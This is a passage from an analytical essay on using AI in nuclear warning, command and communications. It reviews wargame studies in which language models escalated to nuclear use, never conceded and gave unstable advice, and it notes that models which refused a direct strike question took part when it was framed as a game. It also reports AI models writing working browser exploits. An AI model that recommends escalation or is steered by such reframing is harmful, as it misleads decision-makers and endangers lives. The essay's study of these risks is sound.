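Commanders would have a serious reason to want the two minutes themselves. On Blair's schedule, the last missiles leave their silos just as Russian warheads may start to land, and an answer at minute 15 would let them leave two minutes before that. The president would still have seven minutes, but would have to choose just as the last radar update came in, and so could be less well informed than with a slower assessment. A third possibility is that officers spend the two minutes checking the software's work, which would improve the warning without changing the rest of the schedule.

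Conventional targeting offers some evidence about how commanders use the time that AI saves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces identify targets. Using it, twenty people in an Army corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand. In the war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and it helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. Commanders used the speed to strike more targets. A president facing a nuclear warning has no wish to do that, but the vulnerability of the silos creates a similar pressure to use any spare minute for action.

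The claim that AI gives leaders time is more convincing for a crisis that lasts days. Durkalec and colleagues expect leaders to deliberate more when they have more time. If AI lets staff compare options in an hour, they could bring the president more options while there is still time to debate them.

A government that wants the president to have the minutes the software saves could write procedures that set the latest possible moment for a decision, based on the missiles' flight time, and forbid staff to press for an answer earlier. Records from exercises would then show whether presidents and their stand-ins took longer to decide once the software was in use, or whether briefers expected an answer sooner.

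### Language models in simulated crises

Most public experiments on AI advice in crises use large language models. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run invented nations against one another in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Those models are now several generations old, and the study had no human players for comparison.

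*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts. The researchers divided 214 national-security experts into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis near Taiwan with no nuclear options. The teams advised the president on what American forces should do, first during a standoff at sea and then after an AI-enabled weapon had accidentally caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models simulated whole teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9.

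Some of the mismatches are directly relevant to using models for advice. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when it received the president's instructions, which included avoiding escalation, perhaps because the instructions ranked protecting American lives first. The discussions that the models wrote for their imaginary teams showed what the researchers called "farcical harmony". The models also made no significant distinction between teams of pacifists and teams of "aggressive sociopaths", whereas Peters's forecasts would need software that can tell one Chinese leader from another.

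*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a newer experiment, the most widely reported one, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both players assess the situation, forecast the opponent's move, declare an intention and simultaneously choose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action may differ from the declared intention. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total.

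In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear moves. On an escalation scale that runs up to 1,000, GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

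Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe the alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI that followed Payne's tournament. The game's rules explain part of the result. Territory moves towards whichever side escalates further, a large enough lead wins outright, and deaths don't affect the score, so a player that wants to win has a reason to escalate. The game also includes random accidents that push a move one to three steps higher. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 of these accidents and objects that Payne's charts include them in the models' totals. Payne does state that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, so Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war in the tournament.

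League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a similar game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. Their AI players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. This surprised the designers so much that they raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They conclude that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from.

Some of this escalation may come from the abstraction of computer wargames, a problem older than language models. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" and nuclear use increased. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by the scholar John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted games encourage escalation because they hide the human cost. Payne suggests that the models may lack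 the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that the taboo against nuclear use is weaker than people think and has never faced enough pressure to break.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing models as advisers. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, a model must recommend one of five steps, from no escalation to nuclear use, for a real nuclear-armed state. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

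The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of escalation responses and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Payne's figure of 95% is much higher partly because it counts whole games rather than single choices. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 choices, counting both players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used at least once in about 47% of games. The rules of the game and the pressure of playing against an opponent probably explain the rest of the gap.

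The advice was also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear step in others. For DeepSeek's model, the share was 42%. Two officers who asked the same question a minute apart might therefore be advised differently, one to threaten nuclear war and the other to wait.

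A model's decision can also depend on the wording and language of the crisis it is given. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that rephrasing a crisis or running it again changed the models' decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models an invented conflict in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them won the game. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

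Variation between runs is useful to Keay because he wants many different paths, but it is a serious defect in a tool that gives a president one recommendation. It also means that people learn very little from a single model answer reported in a briefing or a newspaper.

The simulations raise doubts about using AI to model an adversary. In Payne's tournament, each model kept its own style whichever country it led, so a forecast of an enemy's reaction might mostly reflect the model's own habits. If the model also never concedes, it will miss the ways a crisis could end with the enemy backing down, which planners most need to find. Jensen and colleagues offer some evidence that models do draw on what they know about each state. Their models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. In a small sample that the researchers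 read closely, a quarter of the responses for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The researchers could not tell whether the differences between states were accurate or biased.

None of these studies had a trained officer read a model's advice and decide what to do with it. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use models to advise strategists and shape their discussions. His results are therefore a warning about what such advice might contain, though how much harm it could do depends on the people who receive it.

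### Whether people check the advice

A person who reviews a machine's recommendations is a safeguard only if they reject the bad ones. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves more trust than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

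Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most.

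Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. The advice was wrong in about half of these trials, and in those the estimated rate was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

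Both groups disregarded correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The figure is a share of nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with participants and they had no reason to change their answer.

The experiment is good evidence that future officers can do better than the public at this task, but it cannot show that training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and they identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the public. They were about 22 years old, and nobody has run the same test on the generals and presidential advisers who would receive nuclear advice.

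The researchers left the harder rounds out of this comparison. Those rounds hid a key feature of the aircraft, so nobody could verify the recommendation. An adviser who asks how Beijing would react to a strike can almost never verify the answer either. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine did not mention it. These may be the more serious failure for a tool that lists options, since a president has little reason to ask about a response that is not on the list.

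### Making the advice safer to use

Training is the remedy with the most evidence behind it, although the evidence is indirect. A short course might not be enough, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it most. A president who has had one briefing on the software might be in that group. Durkalec and colleagues recommend using new tools in nuclear exercises. Organisers could plant wrong recommendations in some of those exercises and count how often experienced staff accepted them, which would fill the largest gap in the published research.

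The cadets did respond to uncertainty about the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. But the researchers had chosen at random whether each recommendation was right, so the description was unrelated to accuracy. A government that wants officers to trust such descriptions must make sure they are true, and it has almost no data for doing this with forecasts of nuclear decisions. It would be more honest to show how much the answer changed between runs, between models and under different assumptions about the enemy than to print a single figure of 68%.

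Disagreement between models could also protect against false confidence. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences in escalation answers between 27 of the 28 possible pairs of their eight models, so a second model from another developer would often disagree with the first. Several copies of one model are less likely to disagree, as the harmonious discussions in Lamparth's experiment suggest. Durkalec and colleagues warn that contradictory tools could cause confusion and paralysis. That danger is greatest in the seven minutes of Blair's schedule. Over several days, staff can use a disagreement to identify which assumption to examine next.

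Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before it enters service. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 appeared restrained in games without a deadline but behaved quite differently when time was short, so a red team that tested only games without a deadline would have missed this. Consistent behavior does not show that a model is safe either. Of the eight models Jensen and colleagues tested, Gemini was the most consistent in escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. They advise testing the complete system that staff would use, including its instructions and documents, because it may behave differently from the bare model.

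Developers may be able to correct some of what a red team finds. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), two simple changes to a model's set-up showed promise in reducing escalation during a simulated 14-day conflict. The researchers used a small model without safety training. They also did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved their other aims, so a tool that always advised restraint would do well on the test but be of little use to a planner.

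Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that a promise to keep a human involved gives a false sense of security, because staff may trust the software too much or distrust it when speed is critical. They would assess all these checks together using a method from nuclear power regulation, which traces each way an accident could start and multiplies the chances of each safeguard failing. As an example goal, they suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million per year.

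An invented example illustrates their method. Suppose the software produces one faulty strike recommendation a year, an automatic check misses one in 100, and a reviewing officer accepts wrong advice 8% of the time, roughly the cadets' rate. If a second officer with the same error rate works from the original reports, about one faulty recommendation reaches the president every 16,000 years. If the second officer reads only what the first has approved, and accepts it, one gets through every 1,250 years. To meet the goal of one in ten million a year, the president would have to reject all but one in 640 of the faulty recommendations in the first case, and all but one in 8,000 in the second. The true error rates are unknown, and Saltini and Pan acknowledge that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify. But whatever the exact rates, a second reviewer, like a second sensor, adds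 little protection if they share the first one's errors.

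## Keeping communications and systems working

A president's choice has no effect until it reaches the crews who would carry it out, and an enemy has good reason to stop it on the way. A leader who expects to lose contact with the forces within half an hour may feel forced to give the order at once, even on a doubtful warning, while one who is confident that orders will still get through the next day can wait for the radar data or the first detonation.

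The tradeoff that sets an alert threshold also applies to launching. Let p be the chance that the warning is real, W the harm of launching by mistake, L the harm of losing the ability to retaliate, and q the leader's estimate of the chance that an order would still get through after an attack. Launching early looks better than waiting when p × (1 − q) × L is greater than (1 − p) × W. Raising q from 50% to 95% cuts the left side to a tenth of its value. A leader who would have launched once the warning seemed 50% likely to be real would then wait until it seemed about 91% likely. Because q is the leader's estimate, a sturdier network reduces the pressure to launch early only if leaders know about it and trust it. Such trust is harder to achieve with software whose choices nobody can explain.

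In 2026 RAND, a research organisation, studied non-nuclear command systems for the British Foreign Office and came to a similar view. Resilient command can strengthen deterrence, while doubt about whether command and retaliatory forces would survive an attack may give a state a reason to strike first. But RAND thought current trends might do more harm than good overall, because armed forces increasingly depend on commercial networks and opaque automation, and feel pressure to decide faster.

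### Finding a route for the message

At a 2025 symposium, Major General Ty Neuman, who planned future programmes for the Air Force command in charge of bombers and land-based missiles, described AI software that would find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he said signals would be "going in 100 different directions", some of them compromised, and no human operator could tell which. Hays likewise suggests that AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute traffic faster than people could. Both ideas are proposals, and the nearest existing work Hays cites is the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, a conventional programme in which many linked nodes can relay data. The Air Force has not formally brought it into nuclear operations.

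AI routing software would collect data on each link, such as delays, error rates and signs of tampering, and estimate how likely each route was to deliver a message intact and on time. It would then send the message and keep updating its estimates. Civilian networks have long used hand-written rules to steer traffic around broken links. Machine learning might make it easier to guess which working links an enemy controls.

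A hypothetical example shows the possible gain and its limits. Suppose four separate routes connect a command post to a missile base, each with a 50% chance of surviving an attack, and operators working by hand have time to try two.

| Arrangement | Chance that the message arrives |
|---|---|
| Operators try two routes | 75% |
| Software tries all four | 94% |
| Software tries all four, but fails one time in ten | 84% |
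| The same software, with operators ready to try two routes if it fails | 92% |

The software helps a lot even if it is imperfect, and keeping the manual procedure makes up for most of the loss when it fails. But the operators have to notice the failure, which is easy if the software crashes and hard if it reports a delivery that never happened. The routes must also be separate. Hays warns that many important sites cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs. If all four routes passed through one station with a 50% chance of survival, no software could raise the chance of delivery above 50%.

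Route-finding is less useful for the launch order itself than Neuman implied. The order is short, and the military already relays it over several kinds of link. Crews check its codes against their own, so a copy that takes a slow or suspect route does little harm, and commanders can send the order by every route at once. Submarines have the fewest alternatives. After an attack, an aircraft trailing a long wire antenna may be the last transmitter able to reach them, which would leave software no other route to choose.

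Choosing the right route matters more for traffic that needs high capacity or two-way conversation, such as sensor data or the president's conference call. A poor choice could cut off a key official, which Hays calls a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority. A hand-written rule could guard against this by forbidding any new route that drops a listed participant, even if the software would otherwise choose it.

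Neuman wanted a human in the loop to make sure the transmitted data were exactly right, because corrupted data would make the software's output worthless. A person can check this by comparing the message received with the one sent. But if, as Neuman also said, no operator can tell which paths are compromised, that person cannot judge the choice of route.

### Noticing jamming and intruders

Programs can look for intruders by flagging departures from a record of normal network traffic, much as they look for unusual activity in satellite images. The same approach can detect jamming, which shows up as a sudden rise in noise or lost messages. It should work better on nuclear command networks than on office networks, because command networks have fewer users and stricter message formats, so a stray connection is easier to spot.

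There is little public evidence for this use inside nuclear command. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the 2025 panel that trends in cybersecurity data "could also be useful for decision makers", which TWZ describes as a passing remark. Hays reports that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing autonomous software agents to defend important military networks, though the programme is not specific to NC3. He ranks tools that only flag anomalies for an operator among the low-risk uses, and puts detection of forged signals in the highest-risk category if it can trigger retaliation automatically.

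Intrusion-detection software trained on peacetime traffic might also raise many false alarms in a crisis, when officials log in from emergency sites, traffic multiplies and operators have no time to check the alerts. Developers can reduce the problem by adding traffic recorded during large exercises to the training data, although exercises don't include damaged equipment or real interference.

Operators also have to work out what caused an anomaly. RAND notes that cyberattacks, jamming and attacks on satellites are often hard to attribute. A link may fail because of a solar storm, a broken part, jamming meant for a conventional battle, or the opening of a nuclear attack. Software that compares the failure with weather and maintenance records could quickly rule out some of these causes, which might do more to calm a crisis than detecting the failure. A program that labelled every unexplained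 failure "hostile" would make the crisis worse.

The reason to let the software respond by itself, for instance by disconnecting a suspect computer, is speed. A mistaken disconnection wastes an hour's work in most organisations, but in a nuclear command network it could remove a working link during an attack. Operators might reasonably allow automatic disconnection only where another tested route remains open.

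Some spying also leaves no anomaly to find, because recording a radio signal changes nothing on the network that sent it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decode once they can, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

### Predicting breakdowns

Predictive maintenance has the best record of use of the four, though mostly outside nuclear command. TWZ reports that the US military already uses AI tools in maintenance and logistics. Rose wanted to apply it to nuclear communications, using past data to plan repairs and upgrades and to avoid unexpected interruptions. For example, a program might detect from sensor data that a generator's heat and vibration are rising as they did before earlier failures, and recommend that the crew replace a bearing the next week.

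The errors are fairly harmless. If the program misses a fault, the equipment fails as it would have without the program, and if it raises a false alarm, a crew inspects a working machine. Nobody has to act within minutes. The benefit grows when equipment has a backup. Suppose two relay stations are each unexpectedly out of service 2% of the time, independently of each other. Both are then out 0.04% of the time. If better maintenance halves each station's outages, the time both are out falls by three quarters, to 0.01%.

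The obstacle to predicting failures is a lack of data. An airline can learn from thousands of engines, but the American airborne command post is a small fleet of ageing aircraft based on the Boeing 747-200. Many of its faults may be rare or unique, and its planned replacement will start with no failure history of its own. Programs trained on similar civilian equipment could fill part of the gap, but they would predict only wear and faults, not damage from an attack, which worries leaders most. A complete forecast of which links will soon fail would also interest an enemy, so the maintenance records would need almost as much protection as the network.

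### Finding and repairing flaws in software

The case for AI has strengthened fastest in this area, and the evidence comes from civilian software. Programmers normally look for flaws by testing. One common method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash, but no test can try every input. Formal verification, which used to take experts years, proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input of a given kind.

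In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into precise mathematical statements and then proved them for the compiled code, the form that a chip runs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs starting from 239 points in these libraries will not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of the computer. Claude also found flaws that years of testing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's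 *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news summary in Russian.

When language models write proofs, their mistakes do little damage. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. This is a great advantage over AI advice about an adversary, which has no such checker.

Google DeepMind's proof of the encryption code in Signal, a private messaging app, is closer to the needs of a command network. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines to check the reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program follows the protocol. The agents flagged about 1% of the material for people to review. If software can do this for Signal, proving the much narrower code that formats and authenticates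 a launch order looks feasible.

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that people must first specify how a program should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything. A message system proved never to crash might still deliver an order to the wrong unit. The Anthropic proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, while a command centre's computers do many things at once. The software underneath a verified program can also have flaws. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified compression program and found a memory flaw in the supporting code it ran on.

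Old equipment may be hard to verify. Verification needs an exact mathematical definition of the programming language, and astrangeattractor notes in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* that older languages may lack one. The parts of NC3 that have gone longest without scrutiny could therefore be the hardest to prove correct.

AI can also find flaws in code without proving anything about it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test on 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing only the source code, and 20 when researchers also told it which rule each program had to obey. Nuclear command has strict rules too, such as the ban on crews acting on an order without valid codes. Writing those rules precisely enough for software to check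 may be the most useful preparation that managers of nuclear command could make, whichever model they later use.

### The same skills in an attacker's hands

Anyone who can find a flaw can repair it or exploit it. In the bug test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 five and Claude Mythos 5.2 15. Some of the newer models may have remembered bugs from their training data, but scores also rose on the nine bugs that no model recognised when asked. Sonnet 4.5 found none of those, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

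Exploitation has improved even faster. Anthropic had two of its models try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser, all since repaired, into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and its successor Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Attackers and defenders may soon use similar models, so it matters who uses them first. A defender who scans a program with the best available model and installs the repairs first leaves little for an attacker with the same model to find, but an attacker who later gets a better model can look for flaws the scan missed. A program checked only with Opus 4.5 would still have contained at least ten of the bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Nuclear command equipment can stay in service for decades, so its owners would have to search it again with every new generation of models.

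On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The newer American "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses.

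No public source ties these weaknesses, or the attacks in the Firefox test, to nuclear systems. The nearest link is an NSA advisory of 2 December, which urged the owners of national security systems to move faster to the post-quantum standards. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that such systems include those for military command and control and weapons equipment, which would seem to cover NC3. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning concerned a newly disclosed discovery. The NSA called the threat "significant", while a joint statement with two other agencies on the same day said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are consistent if the danger is to data and equipment that must stay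 secure for many years.

Cryptography in a command network keeps messages secret and proves that messages and software come from the right source. Proving the source matters more for nuclear safety, because a forged instruction is more dangerous than an overheard one. Launch crews have their own codes for checking orders independently of the network, but the computers around them may rely on digital signatures to verify software updates. If those signatures fail, an attacker could use the update channel to install malicious software.

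### Old and isolated, or new and connected

Governments modernising NC3 must weigh its old analogue parts against digital replacements. Hays writes that the analogue parts are less exposed to some modern cyberattacks, while digital ones are faster and make recovery easier but add new weak points. RAND reached the same conclusion about conventional command systems, where greater connectivity gives an attacker more places to strike.

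| What happens | Old, isolated equipment | New, connected equipment |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder gets into an outside network | Usually no path to the equipment | The intruder may reach it |
| Someone finds a software flaw | Repair may take a site visit, or be impossible | Repair can be quick if the update channel is trustworthy |
| An attack destroys a relay | Crews switch to a prepared backup, if there is one | Traffic can move to any surviving route |
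| Encryption becomes unsafe | Owners may have to replace the hardware | New software may be enough, if the hardware has spare capacity |
| A shared component fails | The fault tends to stay in one system | The fault can spread |

Isolation is a strong defence against AI-enabled attackers because it reduces the risk from every flaw behind it, including those nobody has found yet. Anthropic makes a similar argument about ordinary software in a study covered by TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Its researchers used Claude to look for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily, and found some in all 11 projects meant for logged-in users. After one report, the makers of OpenSSH, a widely used tool for remote access, made about a fifth of its code unreachable without logging in.

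Isolation lasts only if someone maintains it, and the isolated equipment keeps ageing. The NSA wants agencies to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix at once, as a temporary measure. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that older systems unable to run them face removal by 2030. The NSA also warns that the parts of a computer that verify its own software may be impossible to update after purchase. A government that buys the wrong chips now could end up with connected equipment that is as hard to repair as the equipment it replaced.

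Advances in mathematics could also make the replacement algorithms obsolete. In late November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Experts say the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, but they urge system owners to make sure they can swap algorithms quickly. This is a good argument for connected, updatable equipment, since no government can know which algorithm will be safe in 2050.

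NC3 is probably most vulnerable when old equipment that nobody can update is connected to a new network. Hays sees a growing danger at the points where older systems meet digital components. An old computer that was safe because it was isolated can now be reached, and AI makes its forgotten flaws easier to find. The United States will have this mix of old and new equipment for years, because it is replacing NC3 piece by piece while keeping the whole system running. Engineers can limit the exposure by letting data flow only one way between old and new parts where the task allows it. A missile-warning display, for instance, has to receive data but need not send any back to the sensor.

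The case for AI is therefore strongest for work that people can do beforehand and check without time pressure, such as proving authentication code correct or predicting which generator will fail. Software that reorganises the network during an attack offers a larger gain, but much less evidence supports it. RAND wants personnel to keep the skills to operate when systems degrade, and Hays prefers designs in which one failure does not bring down the rest. For message routing, that would mean crews still practise sending orders by hand over the old links, with the software switched off.

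## Whether one side's better warning makes both sides safer

A false alarm in Washington could kill people in Moscow and Beijing, so Russia and China also have an interest in how well the American warning system works. The strategic case for AI in warning and command starts from this shared interest and rests on three premises:

1. More accurate warning and surer communications make a government more confident that it could retaliate after an attack.
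2. A confident government feels less pressure to launch early, or to give junior officers or machines the authority to launch.
3. Its rivals are safer when it feels less of that pressure.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected AI, if properly used, to improve warning and make second-strike forces more resilient, which would strengthen deterrence. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official who worked on the aircraft-identification experiments, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that people in a hurry rely on quick, intuitive judgement. Software that recognised a launch sooner could give a leader time for slower reasoning.

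The step from better warning to greater confidence is the weakest part of this argument. Better warning helps a government launch its missiles before their silos are hit, but it does not help the missiles survive in those silos, so a country with most of its weapons in silos might respond by relying more on launch on warning. Communications that survive an attack are a safer improvement, because they are most useful to a government that waits.

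### How the same tools threaten a rival

Horowitz also sets out the opposing argument. A government that thought its missiles were no longer hidden might feel pressure to fire them first in a crisis, or to launch on warning. Drones could watch for the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and algorithms could combine the drones' images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the trucks almost in real time. Sensors placed in advance in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect missile submarines as they passed. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has tried to build large sets of ocean data and train software that tracks better than people do.

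Leaders who are surer that they could still retaliate after an attack need a more convincing warning before they launch. One country's improvement could therefore make both less safe if it leaves the other less sure of retaliating. Suppose two rivals each start with an 80% chance of being able to retaliate, and one adopts AI that makes its own command network sturdier and also tracks the other's mobile missiles. Its own chance of retaliating would rise, but its rival's would fall, and the rival might then launch on a less convincing warning.

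| | Chance of retaliating after an attack | How likely a warning must seem before launching |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries at first | 80% | 71% |
| The country that adopts AI | 95% | 91% |
| Its rival | 50% | 50% |

Once one country adopted AI, its rival would launch on a warning that seemed 60% likely to be real, which neither country would have done before. The country that adopted AI is less likely to start a war by mistake, but more likely to suffer one that its rival starts by mistake. The percentages depend on an arbitrary assumption that a mistaken launch is half as harmful as losing the ability to retaliate, but the two countries' thresholds for launching would move in opposite directions under any such assumption.

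### Whether software could find the missiles

Horowitz doubts that AI alone would make a disarming strike practical. An attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, send the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them.

The longer an attacker takes to strike after sighting a mobile launcher, the more warheads it needs. As a rough calculation, a launcher driving at 60 km an hour could be anywhere within 30 km after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead destroyed every launcher within 3 km, covering that area would take about 100 warheads for a single launcher. After five minutes the area is only about 80 square kilometres, and three warheads might be enough. Real launchers keep mostly to roads, which makes the attacker's task easier, but they can hide in tunnels, which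 makes it harder. Software can shorten the time between a sighting and an order but not the missile's flight, so it would help most if the attacker's weapons were already close or could receive new positions on the way.

The attacker also has to find nearly all of a country's mobile launchers, because each one that survives could devastate at least one city. If the country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, about five survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is under 1%. At 99% per launcher, that chance is still only 37%.

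Submarines are probably safer still. Small underwater drones have little power, and communicating underwater is hard, so they would struggle to follow a submarine and report its position. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrows, but even monitoring them would take so many sensors that an attacker would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as AI. Horowitz warns that the danger would grow if all these technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

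But a threatened government cannot wait for certainty. It does not know how well its rival's secret systems work, and Horowitz notes that perception, rather than reality, drives national behaviour.

### Which uses help and which threaten

Some uses of AI fit only one of the two arguments, while others fit both.

| AI use | Helps its owner wait | Threatens the rival's ability to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
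| Predicting breakdowns, proving authentication code correct, rerouting orders | Yes | Hardly |
| Removing false missile tracks | Yes | Hardly |
| Finding submarines | A little, by revealing one close to the coast | Yes |
| Following mobile launchers | Yes, if their behaviour shows that no attack is coming | Yes, by showing where to aim |
| Merging intelligence into one live picture | Yes | Yes |
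| Drafting strike options faster | Yes, if leaders use the time to think | Yes, if they use it to catch launchers before they move |

War on the Rocks' *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) describes how the same machine learning, by detecting launcher movements and merging intelligence, could give commanders more time to decide or help them foresee a nuclear strike and pre-empt it.

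The software's choice of words can push its users towards one response or the other. Scharre and Depp give the example of an algorithm trained to recognise the signs of a missile being fuelled. A report of "fueling" may lead an analyst to look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the image may not support and that gives a reason to strike first.

A government could also limit the detail its warning software reports. Strategic warning requires knowing how many launchers have left their garrisons and whether they are behaving as they do in exercises, while targeting requires each launcher's current position. Software that reported only the launchers' numbers and behavior would be less threatening, but the rival could not confirm that the government had discarded the positions.

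### How Chinese researchers see American AI

The best evidence that the threat worries a nuclear-armed rival comes from China. Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of the *New York Times*, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies in an article published on 23 November 2026. According to Stanciuc's *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (2026), Chinese military researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI is making it much harder for those missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing.

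The most widely repeated figure comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing. They wrote that the United States could use AI to cut its nuclear decision-making time from "the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". The figure refers to American decisions, though some summaries make it sound as if China's leaders would have 90 seconds.

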